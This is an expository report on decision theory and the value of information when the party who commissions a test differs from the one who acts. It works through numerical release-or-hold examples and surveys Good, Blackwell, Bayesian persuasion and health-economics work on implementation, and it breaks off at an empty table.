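# The value of information when one party gathers the evidence and another decides

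## What information is worth to someone who decides alone

In decision theory, the value of information is the gain a person can expect from learning something before making a choice. Planners use the idea to judge whether a medical trial, a safety inspection or a market survey is worth its cost. Most of the theory concerns one person who learns the result and acts on it. In practice, two parties often split the work. For example, a drug company runs a trial and a regulator decides on approval, or an outside laboratory tests an AI system and the developer decides whether to release it. In this report, the observer is the party who gathers, commissions or pays for the evidence but does not choose the action. The decider is the party who chooses the action after hearing the evidence.

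Someone who decides alone never expects to lose from free information that she may ignore, but an observer sometimes expects to lose from the same information, even when the test is accurate and everyone is honest. The difference comes from easily overlooked assumptions in the single-person theory.

### Releasing or holding a product

A manager can either release or hold a product that may be dangerous. These are her two actions. The state of the world, which affects the outcome but which she can't control, is whether the product is dangerous or safe. The payoff is 10 for releasing a safe product, −30 for releasing a dangerous one, and 0 for holding in either state. Before any test, her probability that the product is dangerous, called her prior, is 0.2.

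Releasing then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and holding has 0, so her default action, the one she takes without a test, is to release. She would be indifferent if the probability of danger were 0.25, because the expected gain from a safe release and the expected loss from a dangerous one would both be 7.5. This probability is her action threshold, and she holds only when the probability of danger is above it.

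She can now run a test that either flags the product or clears it. The test's sensitivity is the chance that it flags a dangerous product, and its specificity is the chance that it clears a safe one. For simplicity, both equal q, the test's quality, which is 0.9 here. Out of 1,000 products like this one, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The test flags 180 of the dangerous products and 80 of the safe ones, and it clears the other 20 dangerous products and 720 safe ones. Her posterior is the probability that the product is dangerous given the test result. By Bayes' rule, it is 180/260 if the test flags the product and 20/740 if the test clears it.

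| Result | Chance of the result | Posterior probability of danger | Best action | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.26 | 0.69 | Hold | 0 |
| Clear | 0.74 | 0.03 | Release | 8.92 |

Averaged over the two results, her expected payoff with the test is 0.74 × 8.92, or 6.6. Without the test it was 2. The value of information is the difference, 4.6, before any cost of testing. If payoffs are in money and she cares only about the expected amount, 4.6 is also the most she would pay for the test. In general, for actions a, states s, results r and payoffs u(a, s):

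value of information = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ E[u(a, s) | r] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

The first term is the average of the best she can do after each result, weighted by how likely each result is. The second is the best she can do now.

A perfect test would be worth 6, because she would release all the safe products and no dangerous ones, for an expected payoff of 8. A test has value to her only if some result would change what she does, so a weak test can be worth nothing. At q = 0.55, for example, a flag raises the probability of danger only from 0.2 to 0.23, which is still under her threshold, so she releases whatever the result. The test has value only if its quality is above 4/7, or about 0.57, and its value is then 14q − 8.

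### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decider

The value in the formula is never below zero. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through it step by step. Write f(a, r) for the contribution that action a makes to the expected payoff when the result is r:

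f(a, r) = Σₛ P(s) · P(r | s) · u(a, s)

Adding f(a, r) over all results gives the ordinary expected payoff of a, because one of the results must occur. A person who chooses now must pick the same action for every result and gets maxₐ Σᵣ f(a, r), while a person who waits can pick a separate action for each result and gets Σᵣ maxₐ f(a, r). Let a* be the best action now. For each result, the best action given that result does at least as well as a*, because a* is still available. The informed total, summed over the results, is therefore at least as large as the uninformed one. The two are equal only when a single action is best whatever the result, as with the weak test above.

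So the worst she can do with the result is to disregard it and take a*, which leaves her where she started.

Good was answering a puzzle in the philosophy of probability that A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. If a probability is a relation between a hypothesis and some body of evidence, then the probability that a horse will win given only its jockey is as correct as the probability given everything anyone knows about the race. Ayer asked why anybody should prefer to bet on the second. Good gave the practical answer that the bettor expects to do better. One objection was that this justifies gathering new evidence but not using evidence already in hand. Good replied that consulting one's own records is also an observation and takes almost no effort.

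L. J. Savage proved the result before Good did, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). That book set out the framework Good used, in which a rational person acts as if maximising expected utility under her own degrees of belief. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) credits the theorem to both Savage and Good. Frank Ramsey had proved it much earlier, in a two-page note published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990). He died in 1930, and the note stayed among his papers until the philosopher Brian Skyrms found it in 1986.

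Ramsey's argument uses a graph of the best expected payoff against the probability of danger, which later arguments about observers also use. For the manager, the graph falls in a straight line from 10 to 0 as the probability rises from 0 to 0.25, then stays at 0. The graph is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. A test moves the probability of danger from the prior of 0.2 to one of two posteriors, 0.03 or 0.69, which still average 0.2 when weighted by their probabilities. Her expected payoff with the test is 6.6, which lies on the straight line joining the graph's points at those two posteriors. Her payoff without the test is 2, which lies on the graph itself. The difference, 4.6, is the value of the information. When both posteriors fall on the same straight stretch of the graph, as they do at q = 0.55, the test is worth nothing. Ramsey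 assumed that the decider can adjust her action by small amounts and concluded that the gain is positive unless the evidence is irrelevant, but with only two actions, even relevant evidence can be worth nothing.

The Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson published a version of this result in 1931, and Torsell argues that readers have overlooked how close it comes to Good's. Hosiasson compared two people who place the same series of bets, one of whom knows more about each event. Torsell illustrates this with a bag of coins in which red coins land heads with probability 0.8 and blue ones with probability 0.3, while the average coin is fair. If the bag holds only these two colours, four coins in ten are red. When each bet is one unit at even odds on heads or tails, a person who cannot see the colour expects to win nothing, while one who can see it bets on heads for red and tails for blue, and expects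 to win 0.48 units per bet. Hosiasson's proof covers only repeated bets of this kind, and it relies on assumptions about how often each description turns up that Torsell thinks are unnecessary for her inequality. As in Good's proof, the central step is that the informed bettor departs from the uninformed bet only when she expects to gain by it.

### When one test is better for everybody

The theorem compares a test with no test, but often the choice is between two tests. The main result for that case is in *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell 1951). The paper starts from a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one test is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decider can attain with the first every level of risk that she can attain with the second. This definition is demanding because it covers all possible payoffs. Blackwell's theorem replaces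 it with a condition on the tests alone. One test is more informative than another exactly when someone could reproduce the second by adding noise to the results of the first.

It is easy to show that adding noise to a test cannot make it more valuable. If one result in eight from the manager's test of quality 0.9 is reversed at random, the output is right 80 percent of the time in either state, so it is a test of quality 0.8. Anyone who has the better test can add this noise to imitate someone who has the worse one, and so cannot expect to do worse. In the release example, the better test is worth 4.6 and the worse one 3.2. The theorem about free information is a special case, because enough noise makes any test uninformative. It is harder to prove the converse, that some decider does better with the supposedly inferior test if the noise condition fails. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*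 (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof that the two definitions agree and removed an earlier restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

Many pairs of tests cannot be ranked this way. When there are only two states, Blackwell's comparison depends on the two kinds of error, which for the manager are false alarms on safe products and misses on dangerous ones. Suppose one test has sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.6, and another has sensitivity 0.6 and specificity 0.95. With the payoffs above, the sensitive test is worth 2.5 and the specific one 3.2. If the loss from a dangerous release rises to 100, the manager's default becomes to hold. The sensitive test is then worth 3.8 and the specific one is worth nothing, because even a product it clears is too risky to release. People with different stakes can therefore disagree about which test to run. When one test is more informative in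 Blackwell's sense, everyone who decides alone agrees that it is at least as good, whatever their payoffs and priors.

### What the proof assumes

The argument is short because it takes a good deal for granted besides the test's being free:

- The person who sees the result is the person who acts on it.
- She can ignore the result and take her default action.
- Running the test does not change the states, the payoffs or what other people do.
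- Her beliefs are single probabilities, and she is sure that she will update them by Bayes' rule.

Information can have negative value when the decision maker is not free to ignore it. Suppose company policy requires the manager to hold every flagged product, and the test has a quality of only 0.55. Her expected payoff is then 1.7, compared with 2 without the test, so the test is worth −0.3 to her.

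Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, finds the same dependence for a decider whose evidence does not settle on one probability and who ranks her options by their worst expected payoff. His example amounts to a bet on two coins that pays 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, while refusing pays 0. Each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but the evidence leaves open whether they always match, never match, or anything in between. Before seeing either coin, she refuses the bet and gets 0. She then sees one coin, which gives her no information about whether the other matches. If she must respond to what she sees by betting on one face and refusing on the other, then in the worst case she bets half the time and always loses, for an expected payoff of −½. This loss comes from having to respond to the coin, not from imprecise beliefs alone. If she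 may settle beforehand on a plan that ignores the coin, the value of seeing it is 0. Iskandar proves that the value of information is never negative when such plans are available.

Other failures arise when learning about something changes it. Schwarz (2021) collects several in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. A reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography may sensibly refuse to learn who the villain is, since knowing would spoil the novel. One reply is that reading a novel whose ending one knows is a different act from reading it fresh, so the theorem never applied. This saves the theorem but narrows its scope. In another case, a psychologist puts a dollar into whichever of two boxes she predicts the chooser will take without further information. Without any, the chooser can expect the full dollar. If the chooser reads a note that names the right box with 90 percent reliability,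 she follows it and expects 90 cents. Good's proof doesn't allow for the contents of the boxes to depend on how she is disposed to choose. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) when a rational person would pay not to learn something, and dependence between acts and states is one source of the puzzle cases in this literature. Knowledge can also leave a decider worse off when rivals adjust to what she knows.

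The requirement on updating can be partly relaxed. Graves extends the theorem to people who learn nothing for certain and only shift their probabilities, provided they follow a rule due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Doubt about one's own later reasoning is a more serious problem. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that a person who is unsure whether she will update correctly can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant evidence. The danger depends on the quality of the test. If the manager might mistake a flag for a clearance, or a clearance for a flag, and would act on her mistake, a test of quality 0.6 becomes harmful once she misreads more than one result in seven, and a test of quality 0.9 once she misreads more than about four in ten.

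These conditions hold well enough for a careful person reading a laboratory report, and she can often foresee when they will fail. The requirement that one person both sees the result and acts on it is different, because ordinary institutions deliberately give those roles to different people. The proof uses the same payoffs to choose the action after each result and to calculate the average. If the manager chooses by her payoffs and someone else calculates the average by his, her best action after a flag may be worse for him than her default action, and he cannot ignore the flag for her.

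## What a test is worth to someone who cannot decide

Suppose the manager still decides whether to release the product, but someone else, the observer, pays for the test. Perhaps he is an insurer who covers claims against her firm. They start from the same prior, and the test is truthful and public, so both learn the same result. The observer knows that she will update correctly and then do whatever is best for her.

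### The observer's value formula

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the standard way to calculate what the test is worth to him. Their subject is a person who designs a test to influence someone else, but the calculation works for any test. Let p be the probability of danger, and let a(p) be the action that the decider likes best at that probability. The observer's expected payoff when both of them believe p is then

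v(p) = E[observer's payoff from a(p) | p]

The observer does not know beforehand which posterior the test will produce, so his expected payoff with the test is the average of v over the possible posteriors. Without the test, the decider takes her default action and he gets v at the prior. The value of the test to him is the difference:

observer's value = E[v(posterior)] − v(prior)

In this formula, her payoffs select the action and his measure how good it is.

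Because of that split, a test can have negative value for the observer, which can't happen to someone who decides alone. Her own graph is convex, as in Ramsey's argument, because each action's expected payoff is a straight line in p and she always takes the action whose line is highest. The observer's graph is also made of straight pieces, but her preferences determine which line applies. At the probability where she switches actions, she is indifferent between them, but he usually prefers one, so his graph jumps there. A straight line drawn across the jump can pass above or below the graph.

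If both parties would choose the same action at every probability, the observer's graph is convex too, so a test cannot lower his expected payoff. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no test helps an observer whose graph is concave, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never passes above it. When there are two actions and the graph has a jump, whether a test helps him depends on where the prior and the posteriors fall.

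### The same test with two different priors

Dividing the manager's payoffs by ten keeps the numbers small. Holding the product then gives both parties a payoff of 0, and releasing a safe one gives both 1. Releasing a dangerous one gives the manager −3 and the observer −9.

If p is the probability of danger, her expected payoff from releasing is 1 − 4p, so her threshold is still 0.25. His is 1 − 10p, so his threshold is 0.10. When p is between 0.10 and 0.25, she releases a product that he would hold. His expected payoff v(p) follows 1 − 10p up to her threshold, where it reaches −1.5, and then jumps to 0 because she starts holding.

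Let the test have quality 0.7, and start with a prior of 0.3. The default action is to hold, which gives both parties 0. Out of 1,000 products like this one, 300 are dangerous and 700 are safe. The results are as follows:

- The test flags 210 dangerous products and 210 safe ones. The posterior after a flag is 0.5, and the manager holds.
- It clears 90 dangerous products and 490 safe ones. The posterior after a clearance is 90/580, or 0.155, and she releases.

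The manager's expected payoff with the test is (490 − 3 × 90)/1,000, or 0.22. The observer's is (490 − 9 × 90)/1,000, or −0.32. Both would get 0 without the test, so these are also its values to them. If the observer made the decision, he would hold after either result, because even 0.155 is above his threshold, and the test would be worth 0 to him. He can't lose from a test he is free to disregard, but because the manager decides, he would pay up to 0.32 to prevent this one. If they can make a deal in money, he could pay her the 0.22 she gives up by not testing and still come out ahead.

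If the prior is 0.2 instead, the manager releases by default, which gives her 0.2 and gives the observer (800 − 9 × 200)/1,000 = −1. The test flags 140 dangerous products and 240 safe ones. The posterior for a flagged product is 0.37, so she holds it. The test clears 60 dangerous products and 560 safe ones. The posterior for a cleared product is 0.097, so she releases it. Her expected payoff rises to (560 − 3 × 60)/1,000 = 0.38, so the test is worth 0.18 to her. The observer's rises to (560 − 9 × 60)/1,000 = 0.02, so the test is worth 0.02 − (−1) = 1.02 to him.

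If he controlled the decision, he would hold by default and receive 0. He would release after a clearance, because 0.097 is just below his threshold. The test would then be worth only 0.02 to him.

| Prior | Default action | Value to the decider | Value to the observer | Value to the observer if he had control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Hold | 0.22 | −0.32 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Release | 0.18 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

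Losing control can therefore lower or raise what an observer will pay for a test, depending on what the manager would do without it. If she would hold, the test's only possible effect is to lead her to release. If she would release, the test can lead her to hold, which the observer has no other way to achieve.

In the second case, the observer is willing to pay as much as 1.02 for the test because his position without the test is so bad. He would still never be worse off with control, since for any given test he could copy whatever the decider would have done.

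### The sign rule

There is a quicker way to find the sign. The default action has the same average payoff whether or not anyone runs the test, because the posteriors average out to the prior. The observer can therefore compare the decider's new action with her default one result at a time:

observer's value = Σᵣ P(r) · E[his payoff from her action after r − his payoff from her default | r]

A result matters to him only if it changes the manager's action, and it benefits him only if he prefers the new action at that posterior. With a prior of 0.3, only a clearance changes her action. A clearance has probability 0.58, and releasing at that posterior gives him −0.55, so the test is worth −0.32 to him. With a prior of 0.2, only a flag changes her action. A flag has probability 0.38, and holding saves him an expected loss of 2.68, so the test is worth 1.02 to him. In that case he agrees with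 her decision to release the cleared products, but the clearance is worth nothing to him because she would have released them anyway.

An observer who is more cautious than the decider can never lose from a test when the default is to release. The decider will switch to holding only if the result pushes the probability above her threshold, which is higher than the observer's, so he would want to hold too. He can lose when the default is to hold, because a clearance may bring the probability below her threshold but not below his, and she would then release when he would rather hold.

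The pattern reverses for an observer who is less cautious than the decider. A distributor who loses only 1.5 from a dangerous release, for example, has a threshold of 0.40. With a prior of 0.3, the same test is worth about 0.36 to him, because it leads the manager to release products he already wanted to sell. With a prior of 0.2, it is worth −0.03, because a flag raises the probability of danger to 0.37, and the manager then holds a product the distributor would still want to release.

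Some observers want the same action whatever the facts are. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor gets a payoff of 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, and the judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3, so the judge acquits by default. An investigation that always uncovers the truth leads to conviction 30 percent of the time, so it is worth 0.3 to the prosecutor. If the prior were 0.7, the judge would convict by default, and the same investigation would lower the prosecutor's expected payoff by 0.3.

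Higashi, Ozbek and Takeoka (2025), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion*, give an example in which full information has negative value to the person who supplies it. The principal (the observer) supplies information, and the agent (the decider) acts on it. There are two equally likely states. Option f gives outcome x in both, while option g gives y in the first state and z in the second. With the paper's payoffs rescaled to whole numbers, the principal values x at 1, z at 0 and y at −1, and the agent values y at 1, x at 0 and z at −1.

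With no information, the agent takes f and the principal gets 1. With full information, the agent takes g in the first state, which gives the principal −1, and f in the second, which gives him 1. His average falls to 0, so the information is worth −1 to him, or −1/√2 in the paper's units.

Without information, the agent expects 0 from either option, so the example needs an assumption about which she chooses. Higashi and colleagues have her choose f, following Kamenica and Gentzkow's convention that an indifferent decider does what the observer prefers. If she chose g instead, the principal would start from −0.5 and the information would be worth +0.5. A slight change to the prior removes the tie. If the first state has probability 0.49, she strictly prefers f by default and full information is worth −0.98 to the principal. If it has probability 0.51, she strictly prefers g and the information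 is worth +0.49. The example shows that information can have negative value, but the sign depends on the agent's default action.

### When the parties disagree about the probabilities

So far the two parties have agreed about the probabilities but had different payoffs. An observer can also expect to lose from a test when the two have the same payoffs but different priors. Lindstädt (2007), in *Valuing Others' Information under Imperfect Expectations*, starts from the common belief that other people sometimes receive harmful information. The economist Jacob Marschak's usual framework cannot represent this, because it values information by the beliefs of the person who will use it. Lindstädt adds a second decision maker and defines the "cross-value" of information as its value from that person's point of view. This value can be negative.

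In the release example, suppose the observer has the same payoffs as the manager, and so the same threshold of 0.25, but his prior is 0.5 while hers is 0.3. She will still release after a clearance. He expects 500 products in 1,000 to be dangerous, and the test to clear 150 of those along with 350 safe ones. He therefore values the test at (350 − 3 × 150)/1,000, or −0.1, while she values it at 0.22. They disagree because he thinks the probability of danger is still 0.3 after a clearance, which is too high for release.

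Lindstädt also uses the second person's viewpoint to measure how much someone loses because they can process only limited information and have imperfect expectations. His main application is the short-term reaction of stock prices to news, where an investor has to judge how other investors will interpret an announcement.

A difference in priors can also make a test valuable when it would otherwise be harmful. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, describe a politician who wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a policy and can first run a public trial of it. The bureaucrat works harder the more benefit he expects, but his effort is a concave function of that expectation, so each increase in expected benefit adds less effort than the last. If the two share a prior, no trial can raise the effort the politician expects, because good news adds less effort than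 equally bad news removes.

Suppose the policy's benefit is either 0 or 1, and the bureaucrat's effort is the square root of the benefit he expects. If he and the politician both think the chances are even, his effort is 0.71 without a trial. A trial that settles the question leads to an effort of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the politician expects an average effort of 0.5, a loss of 0.21. If she is 90 percent sure that the policy works and he still thinks the chances are even, she expects an average effort of 0.9 from the same trial, a gain of 0.19. She expects the evidence to move his belief toward hers on average, and this outweighs the loss that arises because effort rises more slowly as the expected benefit grows.

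Jakobsen (2021), in *An Axiomatic Model of Persuasion*, allows both kinds of disagreement at once. An outsider who knows how the observer ranks all possible tests, for every set of available actions, can infer nearly everything about both parties' payoffs and priors. A single refusal reveals much less, because an observer who would pay to stop the test may value safety more than the manager does, or may just think the product is more likely to be dangerous.

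Jakobsen points out that the two parties can be the same person at two different times. For example, a manager might think in January that no product should go out if its probability of danger is above 0.10, but know that deadline pressure in June will make her accept anything below 0.25. In January she is in the observer's position, and she may reasonably prefer that nobody run the test. The theorem about free information therefore requires a single decider who will later choose by the standards she uses now.

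### The value of control

In decision analysis, "value of control" means the worth of being able to set an uncertain quantity, which is different from being able to choose the action. Matheson and Matheson (2005), in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, treat information and control as two ways of intervening in a decision problem. Information lets the decision maker see an uncertain quantity before she acts, while control lets her determine what it will be.

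Shachter and Heckerman (2016), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, explain the difference by comparing what someone would pay a clairvoyant to reveal a quantity with what they would pay a wizard to set it. For the manager with a prior of 0.2, a clairvoyant is worth 0.6, the same as a perfect test. A wizard who could make every product safe is worth 0.8, because she would release them all and get 1 instead of 0.2. The wizard is worth more because the dangerous products become safe to release, while with information alone she can only hold them back.

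Learning that a quantity has a good value is different from setting it to that value, though the two are easy to confuse. In Shachter and Heckerman's example, a person would benefit from being able to choose to pay no income tax, but someone who learns that she will pay none has probably lost her job.

To the observer, the manager's action is an uncertain quantity that he would like to set. Shachter and Heckerman distinguish between fixing a quantity at a single value, whatever else happens, and choosing how it responds to the things it depends on. They reserve the term "value of control" for choosing the response. Their example is a demand forecast that a firm uses to plan its stock. Fixing the forecast at "highest demand" would not raise profit, because the forecast would no longer carry information about demand. The firm would gain from a forecast that followed demand more closely, and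 a perfect one would be worth as much as a clairvoyant who knew demand.

The same distinction matters to the observer when the prior is 0.2 and the test is going ahead. If he could only order the manager to hold everything, he would get 0, less than the 0.02 he gets by leaving the decision to her. If he could choose her action after each result, he would choose what she already does. With a prior of 0.3, either power would be worth 0.32 to him, because he wants her to hold after both results.

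Matheson and Matheson also warn against judging an intervention by its perfect version, because a somewhat imperfect one may be worth very little. For an observer the error can be larger, because an imperfect test can have negative value. With a prior of 0.3, a perfect test is worth 0.7 to him, but the test of quality 0.7 is worth −0.32.

### The value of implementation

Health economists faced the same problem when working out which medical research to fund. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) issued guidance on which treatments were worth their cost, but it could not make clinicians follow it. A standard calculation of the value of research assumes that they will. Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2008) drop this assumption in *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information*. They calculate the expected benefit for the four combinations of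 current or perfect information with current or perfect implementation. Implementation is perfect when every eligible patient gets the treatment that the analysis favours.

The release example fits the same layout. Perfect implementation corresponds to the observer's having control, because the action is then always the one he would choose. These are his expected payoffs:

| Who controls the action | Prior 0.3, no test | Prior 0.3, test | Prior 0.2, no test | Prior 0.2, test |
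|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | 0 | −0.32 | −1 | 0.02 |
| Observer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

Within each prior, the change from left to right is the value of the test, and the change from top to bottom is the value of gaining control. With a prior of 0.3, control is worth nothing to the observer without the test and 0.32 with it, so the test creates a need for control. With a prior of 0.2, control is worth 1 without the test and nothing with it, so the test replaces control. Taking control always changes the value of the test by exactly as much as the test changes the value of control.

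Fenwick and colleagues use simplified models to apply their framework to three treatments that NICE had assessed. They value each extra year of life in full health at £30,000. The amounts below are the most that perfect information or perfect implementation could be worth across all eligible patients.

| Decision | Patients already treated as the analysis favours | Perfect information | Perfect implementation |
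|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing orlistat for obesity | 50% | £2.0 million | £6.8 million |
| Prescribing zanamivir for influenza | 0.3% | £5.6 million | £6.6 million |
| Leaving healthy wisdom teeth in place | 20% | About 0 | £5.7 million |

The evidence against removing healthy wisdom teeth was already clear, but dentists were removing them anyway. More research would have been worth almost nothing, so a planner who looked only at the value of information would have seen nothing to gain, even though persuading dentists to stop could have been worth millions.

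The figures for perfect information assume that everyone follows the findings. Fenwick and colleagues use the term "realizable" for the value of research when nobody makes a separate effort to change practice, which is the same as the observer's value. In their main calculations it is zero, because they assume that research alone doesn't change practice. When they relax that assumption, it can be negative. For example, orlistat at its existing level of use yields a net benefit of £82 per eligible patient, and findings that led doctors to stop using it would eliminate that benefit.

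The paper is not quite consistent about whether better information can lead to worse outcomes. It first says that better information must do at least as well as current information, even when implementation is imperfect. That is true only if practice doesn't move in the wrong direction, and the paper later suggests two reasons why it might. Clinicians may misunderstand the findings, or they may not base their decisions on cost-effectiveness at all. In the second case, stronger evidence that a treatment works can increase its use even when the same evidence shows that it costs too much for the benefit. These clinicians have understood the evidence, but their threshold for using the treatment differs from the planner's.

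Andronis and Barton (2015), in *Adjusting estimates of the expected value of information for implementation*, extend the framework from perfect information to a trial of realistic size. Their example compares two chemotherapy combinations for lung cancer, with 450 patients in each group. Doctors were dividing patients about equally between the two combinations. The trial would be worth £25 million if all doctors immediately adopted the better treatment. Andronis and Barton assume instead that the better treatment's share of patients would rise from 50 to 75 percent, by five percentage points a year, which reduces the trial's value to £8 million.

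That adjustment allows for clinicians who respond slowly, but not for those who want something different. Andronis and Barton assume that any change in practice favours the treatment the trial shows to be cost-effective, so slow adoption can reduce the value of the trial but cannot make it negative. A funder who doubts that assumption has to predict what clinicians would do after each possible finding and value those actions by the funder's own standards.

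## How the observer's payoff changes with the quality of the test

With a prior of 0.3, the observer loses from a test of quality 0.7 but gains from a perfect one, while the manager gains from both. We can find where their interests differ by keeping the test truthful and public and raising its quality q from 0.5, where a result is no better than a coin toss, to 1.

### From a coin toss to a perfect test

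Out of 1,000 products with a prior of 0.3, the test clears 700q safe ones and 300(1 − q) dangerous ones. If the manager releases what the test clears, the expected payoffs per product are:

- manager: 0.7q − 3 × 0.3(1 − q) = 1.6q − 0.9
- observer: 0.7q − 9 × 0.3(1 − q) = 3.4q − 2.7

Her payoff is negative when q is below 0.5625, so she ignores a clearance and holds everything. The test is then worth 0 to both of them. Above 0.5625, the two formulas give the test's value to each of them.

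With a prior of 0.2, only a flag changes her action. When q is above 4/7 (about 0.571), the test is worth 1.4q − 0.8 to her and 2.6q − 0.8 to the observer.

| Test quality | Manager, prior 0.3 | Observer, prior 0.3 | Manager, prior 0.2 | Observer, prior 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest that changes her action (0.5625 or 0.571) | 0 | −0.79 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | −0.66 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
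| 0.7 | 0.22 | −0.32 | 0.18 | 1.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.80 |

As the test improves, the manager's value is flat at first and then rises continuously. Such flat ranges are common in decision problems, and *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) cites earlier work on when a first small amount of information has no marginal value. The observer's value is flat over the same range, because the manager's payoffs determine when the test starts to matter, but it jumps at the end of that range.

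The jump occurs because she is indifferent at her threshold and he is not. With a prior of 0.3 and a quality of 0.5625, a clearance lowers the probability of danger to exactly 0.25. At that probability, releasing a product lowers his expected payoff by 1.5. The test clears 52.5 percent of products, so his overall expected payoff drops by 0.79 when she starts releasing the cleared ones. With a prior of 0.2, she instead switches from releasing flagged products to holding them, which raises his expected payoff by 1.5 for each of the 46 percent of products that the test flags.

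When the default is to hold, the worst test for the cautious observer is one just good enough to persuade the manager to release. As quality improves from there, the test's value to him rises faster than its value to her, because each dangerous product it catches saves him 9 and her 3. Its value to him reaches zero at a quality of about 0.79, where a clearance lowers the probability of danger to his threshold of 0.10. Above that quality, he would make the same decisions as she does. Both want to release safe products and hold dangerous ones, and they disagree only about how much risk to accept. A perfect test (q = 1) removes that risk, so they value it equally.

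Because of this pattern, his support for research on testing depends on how much it would improve the test. Suppose the firm has a test of quality 0.55, which the manager ignores. An upgrade to 0.65 would lower his payoff by 0.49 and an upgrade to 0.75 would lower it by 0.15, but an upgrade to 0.85 would raise it by 0.19. He would oppose the first two and support the third. If the firm adopts the 0.65 test anyway, he will support every further improvement, even those that leave him worse off than he was with the 0.55 test.

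The pattern is reversed for the distributor from the earlier example, who loses only 1.5 from a dangerous release. With a prior of 0.3, the test's value to him jumps to 0.20 when the manager starts to respond to the result, then rises to 0.70 as the test improves. With a prior of 0.2, the value first drops to −0.17, then rises, crossing zero near q = 0.73 and reaching 0.30.

A sudden drop also requires the observer to know the manager's threshold exactly. In one version of Higashi and colleagues' model, the principal knows only a probability distribution over the agent's preferences and averages his payoff across it. Suppose the cautious observer thinks the manager is equally likely to lose 3 or 4 from a dangerous release. With a prior of 0.3, a manager who would lose 4 acts on a clearance only if the test's quality is at least 0.63. The observer's value then falls to −0.39 at a quality of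 0.5625, recovers to −0.28 as quality rises, and falls again to −0.55 at 0.63. If he considers many possible thresholds, his value dips smoothly instead of in steps, but he still loses from tests of middling quality.

### Misses and false alarms

A single number for quality doesn't distinguish between the test's two kinds of error. Let s be the test's sensitivity and t its specificity, so that 1 − s is its rate of misses and 1 − t its rate of false alarms. With a prior of 0.3, a test that the manager acts on is worth 0.7t − 0.9(1 − s) to her and 0.7t − 2.7(1 − s) to the cautious observer. Once she acts on the test, higher sensitivity and higher specificity both raise the payoff for each of them. But they weigh the two errors differently, because a miss lowers his payoff three times as much as hers.

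Take the two tests compared earlier, one with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.6, the other with the figures reversed.

| Test | Manager, prior 0.3 | Observer, prior 0.3 | Manager, prior 0.2 | Observer, prior 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (s = 0.95, t = 0.6) | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Specific (s = 0.6, t = 0.95) | 0.31 | −0.42 | 0.32 | 1.04 |

With a prior of 0.3, the manager would value the specific test nearly as much as the sensitive one, while the observer would prefer that it not be run. Improving its specificity alone would not change the observer's preference, because even a test with no false alarms would need a sensitivity above 0.74 to benefit him. The manager would start acting on such a test at a much lower sensitivity. With a prior of 0.2, both tests benefit both parties, but the two disagree about which test is better.

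An observer who gains from every release, whatever the state, has a different interest in misses. Say he is a salesman who earns 1 for each product released. With a prior of 0.3, the manager holds by default, so a test is worth the probability of a clearance to him, which is 0.7t + 0.3(1 − s). He likes specificity, because it gets more safe products released. He dislikes sensitivity, because every dangerous product the test misses is another sale. With specificity fixed at 0.8, the values are:

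| Sensitivity | Value to the manager | Value to the salesman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 0.38 | About 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

Lower sensitivity helps him until it falls to about 0.38. Below that, a clearance is too weak to persuade her, so she holds everything. The test in this table that is best for him leaves her with almost no gain, which matters when he can choose the test himself.

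If only the combined quality q varies, we can't see that the salesman benefits from misses. His value is 0.3 + 0.4q, which rises with quality because the extra safe products a better test clears outnumber the extra dangerous ones it catches. With a prior of 0.2, he is certain to sell without a test, so he loses from any test she responds to. He loses 0.46 from the weakest such test but only 0.20 from a perfect one, which raises no false alarms.

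### When the parties disagree about the facts

*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021) shows when a rational observer should expect better evidence to move others toward her view. She can't expect evidence to move her own belief in a particular direction, but she can expect it to move the belief of someone who starts from a different prior.

Suppose the observer's prior is 0.5, the manager's is 0.2 and the test has quality 0.8. A flag raises her probability of danger to 0.5, and a clearance lowers it to 0.06. She expects a flag 32 percent of the time, and with those weights her posteriors average 0.2. He expects a flag half the time, so by his reckoning they average 0.28. He predicts that the test will move her towards him. She makes the same prediction in reverse, and expects his belief to fall from 0.5 to an average of 0.39. Both predictions grow stronger with the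 quality of the test:

| Test quality | Average of her posterior, as he expects it | Average of his posterior, as she expects it |
|---|---|---|
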